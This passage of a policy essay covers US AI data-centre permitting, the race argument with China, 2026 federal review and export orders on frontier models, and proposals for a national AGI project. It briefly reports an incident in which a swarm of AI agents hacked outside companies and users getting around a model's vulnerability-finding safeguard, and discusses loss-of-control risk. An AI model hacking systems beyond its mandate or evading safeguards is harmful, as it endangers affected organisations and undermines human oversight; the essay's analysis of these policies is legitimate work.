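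Andreessen Horowitz's summary of its advice doesn't mention permits or power. The firm asked for a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups computing power, data and testing tools, and compared it to the federally funded centre in Illinois where Andreessen helped to write Mosaic. The firm usually wants less government, but this request suits an investor in startups, which mostly rent their computing power and would never own a 5-gigawatt site. The omission doesn't suggest opposition to power plants, since Andreessen's manifesto calls for a thousandfold increase in energy use, and Verdon's e/acc treats using more energy as the purpose of civilisation.

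The plans differ on what the government should ask for in return for faster permits, but not along the line between safety advocates and accelerationists. Biden and IFP wanted to offer faster permits in exchange for security commitments, while Anthropic and Trump were willing to offer them without that condition.

### Why someone who fears AGI would build it at home

The usual argument for building data centres in America is that somebody will build them anyway, so they should be under American law. A company can train a model wherever it finds enough electricity and serve customers elsewhere, and the Gulf states have offered cheap power and large investments. IFP argues that the American government can oversee the development of powerful models at home and prevent bad actors from misusing them. Safety advocates also favour American sites because the government could inspect or stop a training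 run much more easily in Texas than in Abu Dhabi.

This argument works only if faster permits move data centres to America without adding to the total. If chips are the scarcest input, American power mainly determines where they go. But if power is scarcer, each site that opens early lets a company train a larger model sooner. IFP says both are in short supply, but calls new power generation the greatest bottleneck for multi-gigawatt clusters. Anthropic expected that a lack of infrastructure might start to limit American AI significantly by 2028. If they are right, faster permits would speed up AI development as well as move it to America. Accelerationists should welcome that, but it should worry safety advocates.

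America can also influence where companies build data centres by limiting the chips it licenses for foreign sites, as Biden's Diffusion Rule would have done. Someone who cares where data centres are built, but not how quickly, should want that rule back more than faster permits.

The risk of theft is another reason to build data centres in the United States. Training a powerful model is very expensive, but anyone who steals it can run it for far less, without the developer's safeguards. A theft by China could also erase the lead that Amodei hopes to use for safety work. American intelligence agencies can do more to protect sites on American soil, and IFP expects fewer theft attempts there.

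Hackers can attack over the internet from anywhere, and IFP says that American companies are ill-equipped to keep out the most capable ones. Secure hardware, staff screening and constant testing probably protect a model more than its location does. The risk of theft therefore supports IFP's plan much better than Anthropic's, because only IFP would require companies to take these precautions as a condition of building faster.

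Some safety advocates would want construction to be easier even if AI did not exist. Bensinger's joke that doomers are accelerationists about most things describes them well. They could support a geothermal plant in Nevada and oppose the training cluster that buys its electricity. It would be hard to write a law that helps one without the other, since a grid carries power to whoever pays for it. Anthropic separates the few enormous sites that companies need for training from the many smaller ones that run finished models for customers. A law could in principle speed up only the smaller sites, although Anthropic makes the distinction in order to get both kinds built.

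The strongest reason for a safety advocate to support faster permits is that the government could attach conditions to them. AI companies badly want electricity, so a federal agency that controls land, loans and approvals could ask for independent testing or a right to inspect in return, without first creating a licensing system for AI. An accelerationist would have no reason to add such conditions. But the government loses this leverage once every project can get a quick permit, because no company then needs to accept conditions for one. Trump gave up some of the leverage in his July 2025 order, and Congress gave up more in 2026.

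### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress had tried for years to change the permitting rules. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have cut the time opponents have to sue over a project from six years to 150 days. Republicans had added an exception that let the Trump administration keep blocking offshore wind farms, so only 11 Democrats voted for the bill and the main clean-energy trade group withdrew its support. The bill stalled in the Senate.

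Two Democrats and three Republicans in the House tried to solve this problem in early 2026 with the FREEDOM Act. Heatmap, which obtained a copy, reported that the bill would stop officials from cancelling a project that already had its permits, unless that was the only way to prevent a clear and immediate harm. A fund would compensate companies when the government revoked a permit or missed its deadlines. Wind developers wanted protection from Trump, and oil and gas companies feared that a future Democratic president would treat them as Trump had treated wind.

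Neither bill became law by itself. In September 2026 two senators from each party introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA. It took parts of the SPEED Act and a dozen other measures, which Johnson (2026), in *Senators Revive Permit Reform 'Dirty Deal' with Trump White House*, lists. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. These are the changes that matter most for data centres, mainly as Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk* describes them:

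- Agencies must finish full environmental reviews within two years and smaller assessments within one.
- Opponents have 150 days to sue under NEPA, and courts may not halt a project or cancel its permits.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gains power to approve transmission lines between states. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed the bill as a whole, thinks lines that used to take a decade could take half as long.
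- Large data centres must pay for the grid upgrades they need and report how much energy they use. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* gives the threshold for the cost rules as 20 megawatts.
- In most cases, agencies may not revoke or suspend a permit that is already in effect, or stop a fully permitted project from operating.

The last of these, a clause protecting federal permits, could matter to safety advocates, although it was written with wind farms and pipelines in mind. If an agency tried to shut down a data centre because of what the owner was training there, the owner might be able to sue, and the agency would then have to prove that it had acted legally. The clause may not cover a site that needed no federal permit, and Congress could still order a shutdown by passing another law. But anyone who wants clusters in America because the government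 can stop them there has a reason to read the exemptions closely.

BAAJA offers speed in return for a condition about electricity bills. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who co-wrote the bill, expects data centres to pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than they would have otherwise, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The charge may protect households, but it will hardly slow construction. OpenAI and SoftBank alone announced plans in January 2025 to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure within four years.

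Making data centres pay for grid upgrades also has very broad support in Congress. Hale (2026) reported in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* that the Ratepayer Protection Act, one of the measures in the package, had won a vote by 417 to 3 in September. Nobody has shown that security or testing requirements would attract similar support, but the vote suggests that the industry can't block every condition.

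Most of the law's supporters have no stake in the quarrel between safety advocates and accelerationists. WSOC-TV's *Energy developers, lawmakers find common ground on permitting changes* describes a coalition of clean-energy developers, oil and gas companies, manufacturers, trade unions and a few environmental groups. Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, said the bill passed mainly because permitting delays were hurting so many parts of society. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, another of its Democratic authors, wanted to connect clean energy to the grid and cut emissions. Forty-six House Democrats voted for it, as did 14 Democratic senators and one independent.

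AI helped the bill along because data centres had increased the demand for electricity and lawmakers wanted to do something about rising prices, which is a different motive from wanting AGI sooner. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, had not endorsed the bill by mid-November, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. The only two Republican senators to vote no were Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has sponsored bills to regulate advanced AI, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who has co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus with Heinrich. Senators' views on AI were evidently a poor guide to how they voted on this bill.

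The bill would probably have attracted most of the same supporters if electricity demand had risen at an ordinary rate and nobody had talked about AGI. It grew out of a 2024 bill that Joe Manchin and John Barrasso, senators from two states that produce a lot of coal, wrote to help energy and mining projects. Nobody can measure exactly how much support came from outside the AI debate, since people often have several motives.

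### The opposition to data centres

Many voters wanted fewer data centres rather than faster approval of new ones. By November 2026, electricity prices had risen by more than 6% in a year and 39% in five years, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Nearby residents also complained about the data centres' noise and water use. Data centres became an issue in races and ballot measures across the country, and anger about them helped Democrats win the midterm elections.

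The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) told Congress, ten days after the election, that voters had rejected the expansion of AI and chosen representatives who champion moratoria on data centres. It called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. Investors also thought the election result had hurt the bill, and TD Cowen, an investment bank, cut its estimate of the chances of passage from 40% to 25%. The Senate passed the bill the following week, before the newly elected Democrats took their seats.

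Calls for a moratorium began well before the election. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national pause on building data centres, to let democracy catch up with the technology. During the debate on BAAJA, Ron Wyden of Oregon sought a vote on banning data centres from public land, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. The ban would have ruled out the federal sites that Biden, IFP, Anthropic and Trump had all relied on.

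The AI Now Institute would also remove the other shortcut in IFP's plan. In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, it asks Congress to protect states' right to declare moratoria and to make clear that the president can't use emergency powers to override local zoning. IFP treats local control as an obstacle to building quickly, while AI Now sees it as one of the few ways people can hold technology companies to account.

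AI Now doesn't belong to either camp. It studies the power of technology companies and the harm AI does now, which puts it closest to AI ethics. In Congress, the main organised opposition to BAAJA came from environmental groups and Native American tribes. They objected to weaker reviews, gas and oil projects, and limits on the government's duty to consult tribes. Jeff Merkley of Oregon complained that the bill would bring "a flood of natural gas for data centers". These objections would also apply to data centres that don't run AI.

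Some safety advocates have good reason to support a moratorium anyway. Yudkowsky wants to stop the training of more powerful models, which companies can't do without data centres. Sanders wants to give democracy time to catch up, which is close to the safety advocates' argument for slowing down until alignment research catches up. But Anthropic could hardly back a moratorium after asking for 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. On this issue it is much closer to Trump than to Yudkowsky, and the safety camp is divided between people who want AGI built carefully in America and people who don't want it built at all.

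Even the safety advocates who might join local opposition to data centres would want something different from it. A company that paid for its own power plant, used little water and made no noise would answer most of the residents' complaints, but Yudkowsky would still want the site closed. A moratorium in one county may also just move a data centre to the next, which satisfies the first county's residents but does nothing about AGI. A national moratorium could send companies to the Gulf, so to slow AI down, America would also have to refuse chips to the foreign sites they chose instead.

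## The race with China as a shared argument

In July 2023 Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had two kinds of conversation about AI in Washington, sometimes with the same person. In one, officials disliked the technology companies and wanted to damage them. When China came up, it became "a completely different conversation", in which America had to beat the Chinese and needed its AI companies to succeed. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, also reports his warning that Beijing uses AI to control its own population and offers the same surveillance tools to foreign rulers, many of whose countries already run Chinese 5G networks.

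Zvi Mowshowitz is far more worried about AI than Andreessen is, but he writes about China in similar terms. In December 2025 he opened *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* by saying that AI would be "central to economic, military and strategic supremacy", whatever other dangers it might present. He thought this was a reason to stop Nvidia from selling the chips to China, whereas Andreessen thought competition with China was a reason for Washington to help AI companies.

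### The premises, and who accepts them

The race argument has three premises:

- Advanced AI will decide which countries are powerful.
- China is close enough to overtake the United States.
- Coming second would be worse than anything that might go wrong because of haste.

Ben Horowitz recalled on his podcast with Andreessen, his business partner, that Donald Trump told them over dinner in 2024 that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a world in which China won would be very bad. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the exchange at length. Horowitz agreed with Trump and said the government should regulate AI when something happened that needed regulation. He compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that went 500 miles an hour.

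People in both camps accept parts of the argument and reject others.

| Person | Will AI decide national power? | Is China close? | Is coming second worse than the risks of haste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Yes | He treats it as a serious rival | Yes, and he thinks the risks are small |
| Sacks | Yes | Three to six months behind | Yes |
| Huang | Doubtful, since he sees AI as ordinary computing | It already has plenty of computing power | No, he doesn't think it matters who is first |
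| Amodei | Yes | Behind, mainly for lack of chips | Yes, if America stops alone |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Behind, mainly for lack of chips | Not if every country could stop together |
| Yudkowsky | No country would control it | It makes no difference | No, since everyone dies whoever builds it |

The safety advocates who use the race argument mostly accept the premise about power, but disagree with accelerationists about how fast to move. Yudkowsky rejects the argument entirely. Alexander thinks China's government doesn't fully accept the premise about power. He thinks it doesn't believe in superintelligence, because if it did, it would be more alarmed that Chinese models are a year or two behind American ones.

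None of the premises is about a policy, so to reach a conclusion about chips or safety laws, someone has to add a claim about how the policy would affect America's lead, and people can add almost any claim they like. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, lists some of the things that companies and the government have defended by citing the race: federal investment, more power plants, weaker environmental and child protection laws, and a ban on state regulation of AI. He calls this "a classic securitisation move", meaning that it turns an ordinary political question into one of national survival and so protects it from democratic scrutiny. He adds that if the companies and the government really cared about the race, they would support chip controls.

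Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, belongs to neither camp but made the same complaint in harsher terms. In *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, he told Semafor that nobody can use the race with China to demand freedom from oversight while "simultaneously arming that very enemy". Many accelerationists would agree with him about restricting chip exports. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says Washington is full of China hawks who support aggressive chip controls and are, if anything, accelerationists about AI. This is one insider's impression, but it is better evidence that Wright's China-hawk accelerationists exist in some number than Wright offered.

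### What safety rules and chip sales would cost

Opponents of AI safety laws claim that the laws would make America lose the race with China. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sympathises with the safety movement, tried to quantify this in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted for the sake of argument that there is a race. Writing in late 2025, before Trump approved the H200 sales, he estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years.

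The rules he has in mind are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Ball. They would make the largest developers publish safety policies, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and tell the government if so. By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he assumes a company would need $25 million to do the work itself. He expects training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would be about a thousandth of the total.

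People who work at AI companies told Alexander that the larger burdens would be staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for the outside audits and location checks on chips that he expects safety advocates to ask for next. America's tenfold advantage would then fall to about 9.8-fold.

For chip sales, he uses the Institute for Progress's projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the administration also allowed large sales of the chip then under discussion, America would add about twice as much.

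These ratios are easier to compare as time. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, and every doubling adds the same amount of time, the safety rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days and the chip sales by eight to 17 months.

Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is ten times too low, so that safety rules add 10% to training costs, and that there are ten such burdens. Together they would double the cost of training and cut the American advantage from tenfold to fivefold. That would be serious, but less so than the chip sales in his example, which would cut the advantage to twofold. Safety rules would have to make training five times as expensive to reduce it that much.

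His estimate for chip sales is less certain, because it depends on how many chips America sells and how good they are. The chip under discussion was more cost-effective than the H200, and Trump decided against selling it. The figures Feith gave the Senate imply that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If the 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved by May 2026 had all been H200s and had all arrived, they would have raised China's total by about 44%. That would have cut America's computing advantage from tenfold to about sevenfold and shortened its lead by two to four months. All 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would have cut the advantage to less than fourfold. Nvidia seems to have delivered far fewer chips than were requested or approved.

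Alexander's conclusion still holds for the laws he was discussing, since two months is much longer than six days, but the margin is smaller and the conclusion doesn't extend to every rule a safety advocate might want. A law that kept each new model off the market for 90 days could shorten America's lead by about as much as the approved chip sales, or less if companies trained the next model while they waited. A year-long pause by America alone could eliminate it. Alexander replies that most people who want a pause want China to join it. That is a good answer to the charge that they would hand China the race, but their case then depends on a treaty rather than on his arithmetic.

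Alexander also thinks that some regulation could make America lose the race. China expects to have weaker models for about ten years, he argues, and plans to make up for it by putting AI into factories, drones and schools faster than America does. Rules that discourage ordinary organisations from using AI would help that plan. His example is a 2024 Colorado law under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must check every year for "algorithmic discrimination". Alexander thus uses the race both to defend the rules that safety advocates want and to attack rules that come from AI ethics. An accelerationist would agree with the attack, which fits the view of critics who place the two camps close together and AI ethics far from both.

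### Wright's objection to supremacy

Robert Wright thinks safety advocates shouldn't seek supremacy. In Nonzero, he argues that Mowshowitz's opening lines are inconsistent with a concern for safety. However well America regulates AI, he argues, it can't protect itself from a pandemic that starts with an AI-designed pathogen in a country with looser rules. Preventing an AI takeover would take even closer cooperation, and Wright doubts that China will cooperate with a country whose priority is supremacy over it. He also doubts that America could carefully control the pace of AI while relying on rapid AI progress to stay ahead, particularly if China responded in kind. He thinks the more likely result is instability and quite possibly war.

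Amodei gives the best answer to Wright, arguing that chip controls can keep America ahead without speeding up its own AI development. Alexander adds that some measures would help with both the race and a treaty. Tags that show where a chip is and how it is being used would make smuggling harder, and inspectors could later use them to check that both countries were keeping to a pause. He also points out that China is having its own debate about whether it can risk being careful. American safety laws might make it easier for Chinese officials who favour caution to argue for similar ones.

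This deals with Wright's worry about speed better than his worry about China's willingness to cooperate. Whether chip controls help or harm a treaty is a separate dispute, but the terms Alexander describes show how hard a treaty would be to negotiate. He notes that America is building AI models while China is still developing its chip industry. If both stopped training models, China could go on improving its chips and would be stronger when the treaty ended. He concludes that a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years for China to catch up, restrict Chinese chipmaking, or compensate America in some other way. China would probably see either of the last two as accepting American supremacy.

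Borrowing the language of the race also carries a political risk. If officials support chip controls because AI decides "supremacy", that argument gives them no reason to slow down once America is ahead. Safety advocates may win the vote on chips but strengthen the case against the other policies they want. The events of 2026 suggest that this danger is real, although Trump would probably have wanted to win the race without Mowshowitz's arguments.

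### Reviewing models before release

The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI safety order on its first day, and Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris that America would win the future of AI "by building". In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in operating systems and web browsers. By early May, White House staff were talking with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a government review of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

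According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. The order they drafted was much weaker. It let companies choose whether to show the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, and it ruled out compulsory licences.

Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Geo News' *Trump's AI oversight executive order explained* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, had called him that morning. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that Sacks had earlier indicated he could accept the draft, and that one official dismissed the effort as something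 "doomers" wanted.

Sacks had three main complaints about the review, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which cites the Washington Post. He argued that companies would feel they had to wait for the government's approval even though the order called the review voluntary, that the review might delay small updates, and that a future president could use it against the industry. Officials replied that small updates were exempt and that a future president wouldn't be bound by Trump's order anyway. Some of them also cited China as a reason to have a review, so both sides within the administration were using the race to support their position.

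The Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump against the order, but their role is less well established than Sacks's. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk called the report false, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It shortened the review period to at most 30 days and directed the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the review as a way to enhance both national security and "our global AI dominance".

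Both safety advocates and companies welcomed Trump's order on access to powerful AI models. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying it "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step in strengthening American leadership in AI, praise that might have come from an accelerationist. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also called it an important step but said a voluntary system wasn't enough. He wanted the government to be able to block releases that threatened national security. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also welcomed the order.

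The clearest opposition came from people who distrust government. In the week before the signing, Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation" was the biggest threat to American innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to letting officials help choose which companies would get early access to a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that he feared an administration could use this power against companies it disliked. His fear was reasonable, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

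Andreessen's position on the order is less clear. Press accounts of the May calls name Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks as the callers, but not Andreessen, although he has sat on Meta's board for years. In 2024 Horowitz, speaking beside him, favored regulating only "when things start happening". Someone with that view might think that a model able to find thousands of security flaws meets the condition, or might agree with Sacks that even a voluntary review goes too far. At the end of June Techdirt mocked Andreessen and Horowitz for having backed a president who was now "shutting down AI", but that isn't evidence of what either man thought of the order.

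### The June controls on foreign access

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department took the much more drastic step of telling Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for everyone.

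The government was apparently worried that users could get around a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness, which it didn't think justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that two days earlier Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic replied that the government should use such a power fairly and on the basis of evidence. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, supported the directive and said some things were more important than "pre-IPO valuation".

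This was close to what Anthropic had asked for, with the important difference that Anthropic wanted some say in the rules. The directive also shows that a race argument can have little to do with safety. If Fable 5 was dangerous because anyone could use it to find vulnerabilities, an American criminal could do as much damage as a foreign one. A ban on foreign users makes much more sense as a way to keep a weapon from rivals than as a way to protect the public.

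OpenAI accepted a milder version of the same treatment. On 26 June it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, offering it first to a small group of approved partners. The company called this a short-term step and said that such close government involvement shouldn't become permanent, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Altman had praised the voluntary review three weeks earlier, so OpenAI evidently supported it only within limits. Sacks's warning that a voluntary system would feel compulsory also seemed more plausible by the end of June than it had in May.

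### Calls to slow down, and the reply

In September the heads of some leading companies went further than any of these measures. On the 12th, Amodei published a call to slow development of the most advanced models, and Altman and Musk supported it. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

A slowdown by the companies could give safety advocates much of what they had wanted since 2023. But it would set the companies back by more than a few days, which raised the question of what to do about China, a question Alexander had been able to avoid. Amodei's answer was to slow China down too, with the tighter chip controls he asked for in the same essay.

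Trump took the race as a reason not to slow down at all. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), when he said that whoever wins with AI wins, he also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. He and Amodei agree that AI will decide national power and that China is a serious rival, but disagree about whether America can safely use any of its lead to slow down.

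Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a fuller version of Trump's answer in October, after Trump chose him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. "The risk of not being first is high," he said (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Townhall, 2026). He said that coming second would increase known and unknown risks, especially from America's adversaries, and that coming first would make it easier to deal with them.

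Clayton's argument is strongest when applied to what an adversary might do with AI. A country with better models can find the holes in its own networks before an enemy does, which was the purpose of the June order. The argument is much weaker when applied to a system that its own builders can't control, because being first to build one doesn't help, and hurrying leaves less time to learn how to control it. Andreessen can accept the argument because he thinks the danger of losing control is small. Amodei doesn't think it is small, but he also thinks being second to China would be very dangerous, and in December he argued against a full pause for that reason. Yudkowsky would say that losing control is the only risk that matters and that Clayton has left it out.

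## Proposals for a government project to build AGI

If being first to AGI matters as much as Clayton says, the US government could try to build it itself instead of leaving it to companies. Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have proposed something like this, usually with the Manhattan Project in mind, the secret wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Of the four policies in dispute between the camps and their critics, this is the most drastic and has the least support.

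### Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known proposal in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The researchers would not have to become government employees. Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, which would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

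He thinks only the government could keep out Chinese spies once stealing American models became their top priority. He also objects to letting a chief executive command what may be the world's most powerful weapon, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in charge of the nuclear arsenal. He worries that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety. Amodei makes nearly the same argument about using a lead for safety in his case for chip controls.

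Aschenbrenner's design is least detailed on safety. He names no test that a model would have to pass and no one with a duty to stop the work. He relies on a chain of command serious enough to make hard choices quickly, though he says he isn't confident that the government would be competent. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials, because Congress and even the vice-president didn't know about the original Manhattan Project.

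Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would also join the project and pool their resources with America's, as Churchill and Roosevelt did in a secret wartime agreement on nuclear weapons. Countries outside the alliance, including dictatorships, could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. But he also calls the project the only sane option and wants it to start early, so it is fair to count him as a supporter. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push Washington into action. An early test came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) describes the incident as the start of that autumn's calls to slow down. President Trump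 responded with a voluntary accord that left the companies separate and in charge of their own models. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so he could still be right.

### What the Commission asked for

In November 2024 the idea got official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first of the 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission describes AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A programme could reach the first target well before the second.

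The Commission asks Congress for the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asks for a "DX rating" for whatever AI developers need. Under the Pentagon's system for ranking orders, this rating would give the government first claim on Nvidia's chips, electrical transformers and space in existing data centres, but would not let it seize a company's property.

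The recommendation doesn't specify who would own the AGI, who would run the programme, what it would cost or what anyone should do if the system proved unsafe. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the Commission's report of almost 800 pages, although one chapter covers competition with China over AI in some detail. Ball suspected that some contributors had inserted the recommendation late to see how people would react. He also found the phrasing odd, quoting the word "usurp" where the executive summary has "surpass", but the lack of a supporting argument is stronger evidence for his suspicion.

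Ball listed questions he thought the Commission should have asked. He wondered whether AGI would work like a bomb or more like electricity, which every modern army needs but nobody thinks of as a weapon. The leading companies take different technical approaches, so somebody would have to choose between them after a merger. Many of their researchers are foreign citizens and might not get security clearance. The government was also trying to break up Google, the largest owner of computing power in the world, which would conflict with making it a partner in a national project.

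He also doubted that AGI would need data centres costing $100 billion, because the next generation of models was reportedly disappointing its makers at the time. That doubt now looks mistaken, as models have since improved greatly and companies have kept planning larger sites. His questions about who would run the project still have no official answer.

All 12 commissioners approved the report and agreed that an AGI project was among its ten most important recommendations. They voted on the whole document, so the vote doesn't show how much each of them wanted the project. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the recommendation by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. His argument was about winning a race and didn't mention the risk of losing control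 of AI. The Obsolete Newsletter, whose author is writing a book about the race to superintelligence, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

### A design with the details filled in

Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI. They spent a year working out details the Commission had not specified. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. The published version has many redactions, mostly in passages about operations against China.

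Harris and Harris propose putting the Department of Energy in charge of the project because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. The department would supervise while AI companies did the work. Most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, including some inside government, thought officials would manage the daily operations of such a project badly.

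Money is one reason to keep the companies involved. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the big cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of what Congress appropriates each year outside programmes like Social Security. They expect a national project to cost considerably more. Private investors would therefore pay for making models more capable and share in the profits from any model that was safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

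The project would need new data centres in remote places. Engineers who looked into adapting existing ones concluded that it couldn't be done. At some sites, a $20,000 attack could have disabled a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months. Harris and Harris say that even good defences wouldn't be enough and that the project must also disrupt Chinese AI programmes from its first day, because an adversary who couldn't steal a model could still wreck the building where it was being trained.

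Harris and Harris say much more about safety than Aschenbrenner or the Commission. In their plan, researchers would report their doubts directly to the people in charge, with legal protection if their employers objected. Major decisions would need several independent approvals, as in the command of nuclear weapons. Leaders could halt the work after a serious security breach, or if controlling a superintelligence looked too difficult. Harris and Harris also hope that better intelligence about China will give America the choice not to build superintelligence.

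It is harder to believe that anyone would use the power to halt. Harris and Harris also write that construction might have to start within months and that a world in which China gets there first would be far worse than the cost and disruption of their plan. Officials who accepted this would find it very hard to stop with a Chinese project close behind. The brothers propose sabotaging the Chinese project to slow it down, so the plan's safety depends on how well the sabotage works. Readers also can't check some of their claims about the threat. They say China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources.

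### Apollo and CERN as models

Matt Chessen, a fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept that AGI may need a national programme. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model and prefer the Apollo programme. Both programmes used about 0.4% of America's economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion in today's terms. But Apollo was civilian and mostly public, and it produced technology that both companies and the armed forces could use.

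Following Jeffrey Ding, they argue that a country gains more power from using a technology widely than from inventing it. Their programme would therefore pay for AI training and for local offices that help small businesses adopt AI, like those that have long advised American farmers. It would also pay for safety research, new nuclear plants and approaches to AI that companies neglect. They warn that secrecy would damage public trust, as nuclear power's association with bombs did. They also say that China builds power stations and other giant projects faster than America does, so America might lose a race that depends on such projects.

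Chessen and Martell's proposal is the one an accelerationist could most easily like, since it would spread AI through the economy and build a lot of power plants. But it is barely a plan to build AGI, and most of the programme would be worth about as much if AGI never arrived. Companies would presumably go on training the most advanced models, and Chessen and Martell don't say who would own them or who could stop a dangerous one.

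Safety writers who want a central project have generally wanted an international one, and they often mention CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. CERN shows that many countries can jointly pay for and share one very expensive machine. But an AI project might need to keep secrets, since publishing the design of a dangerous AI would help everyone else build one. CERN is a poor model for that because its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

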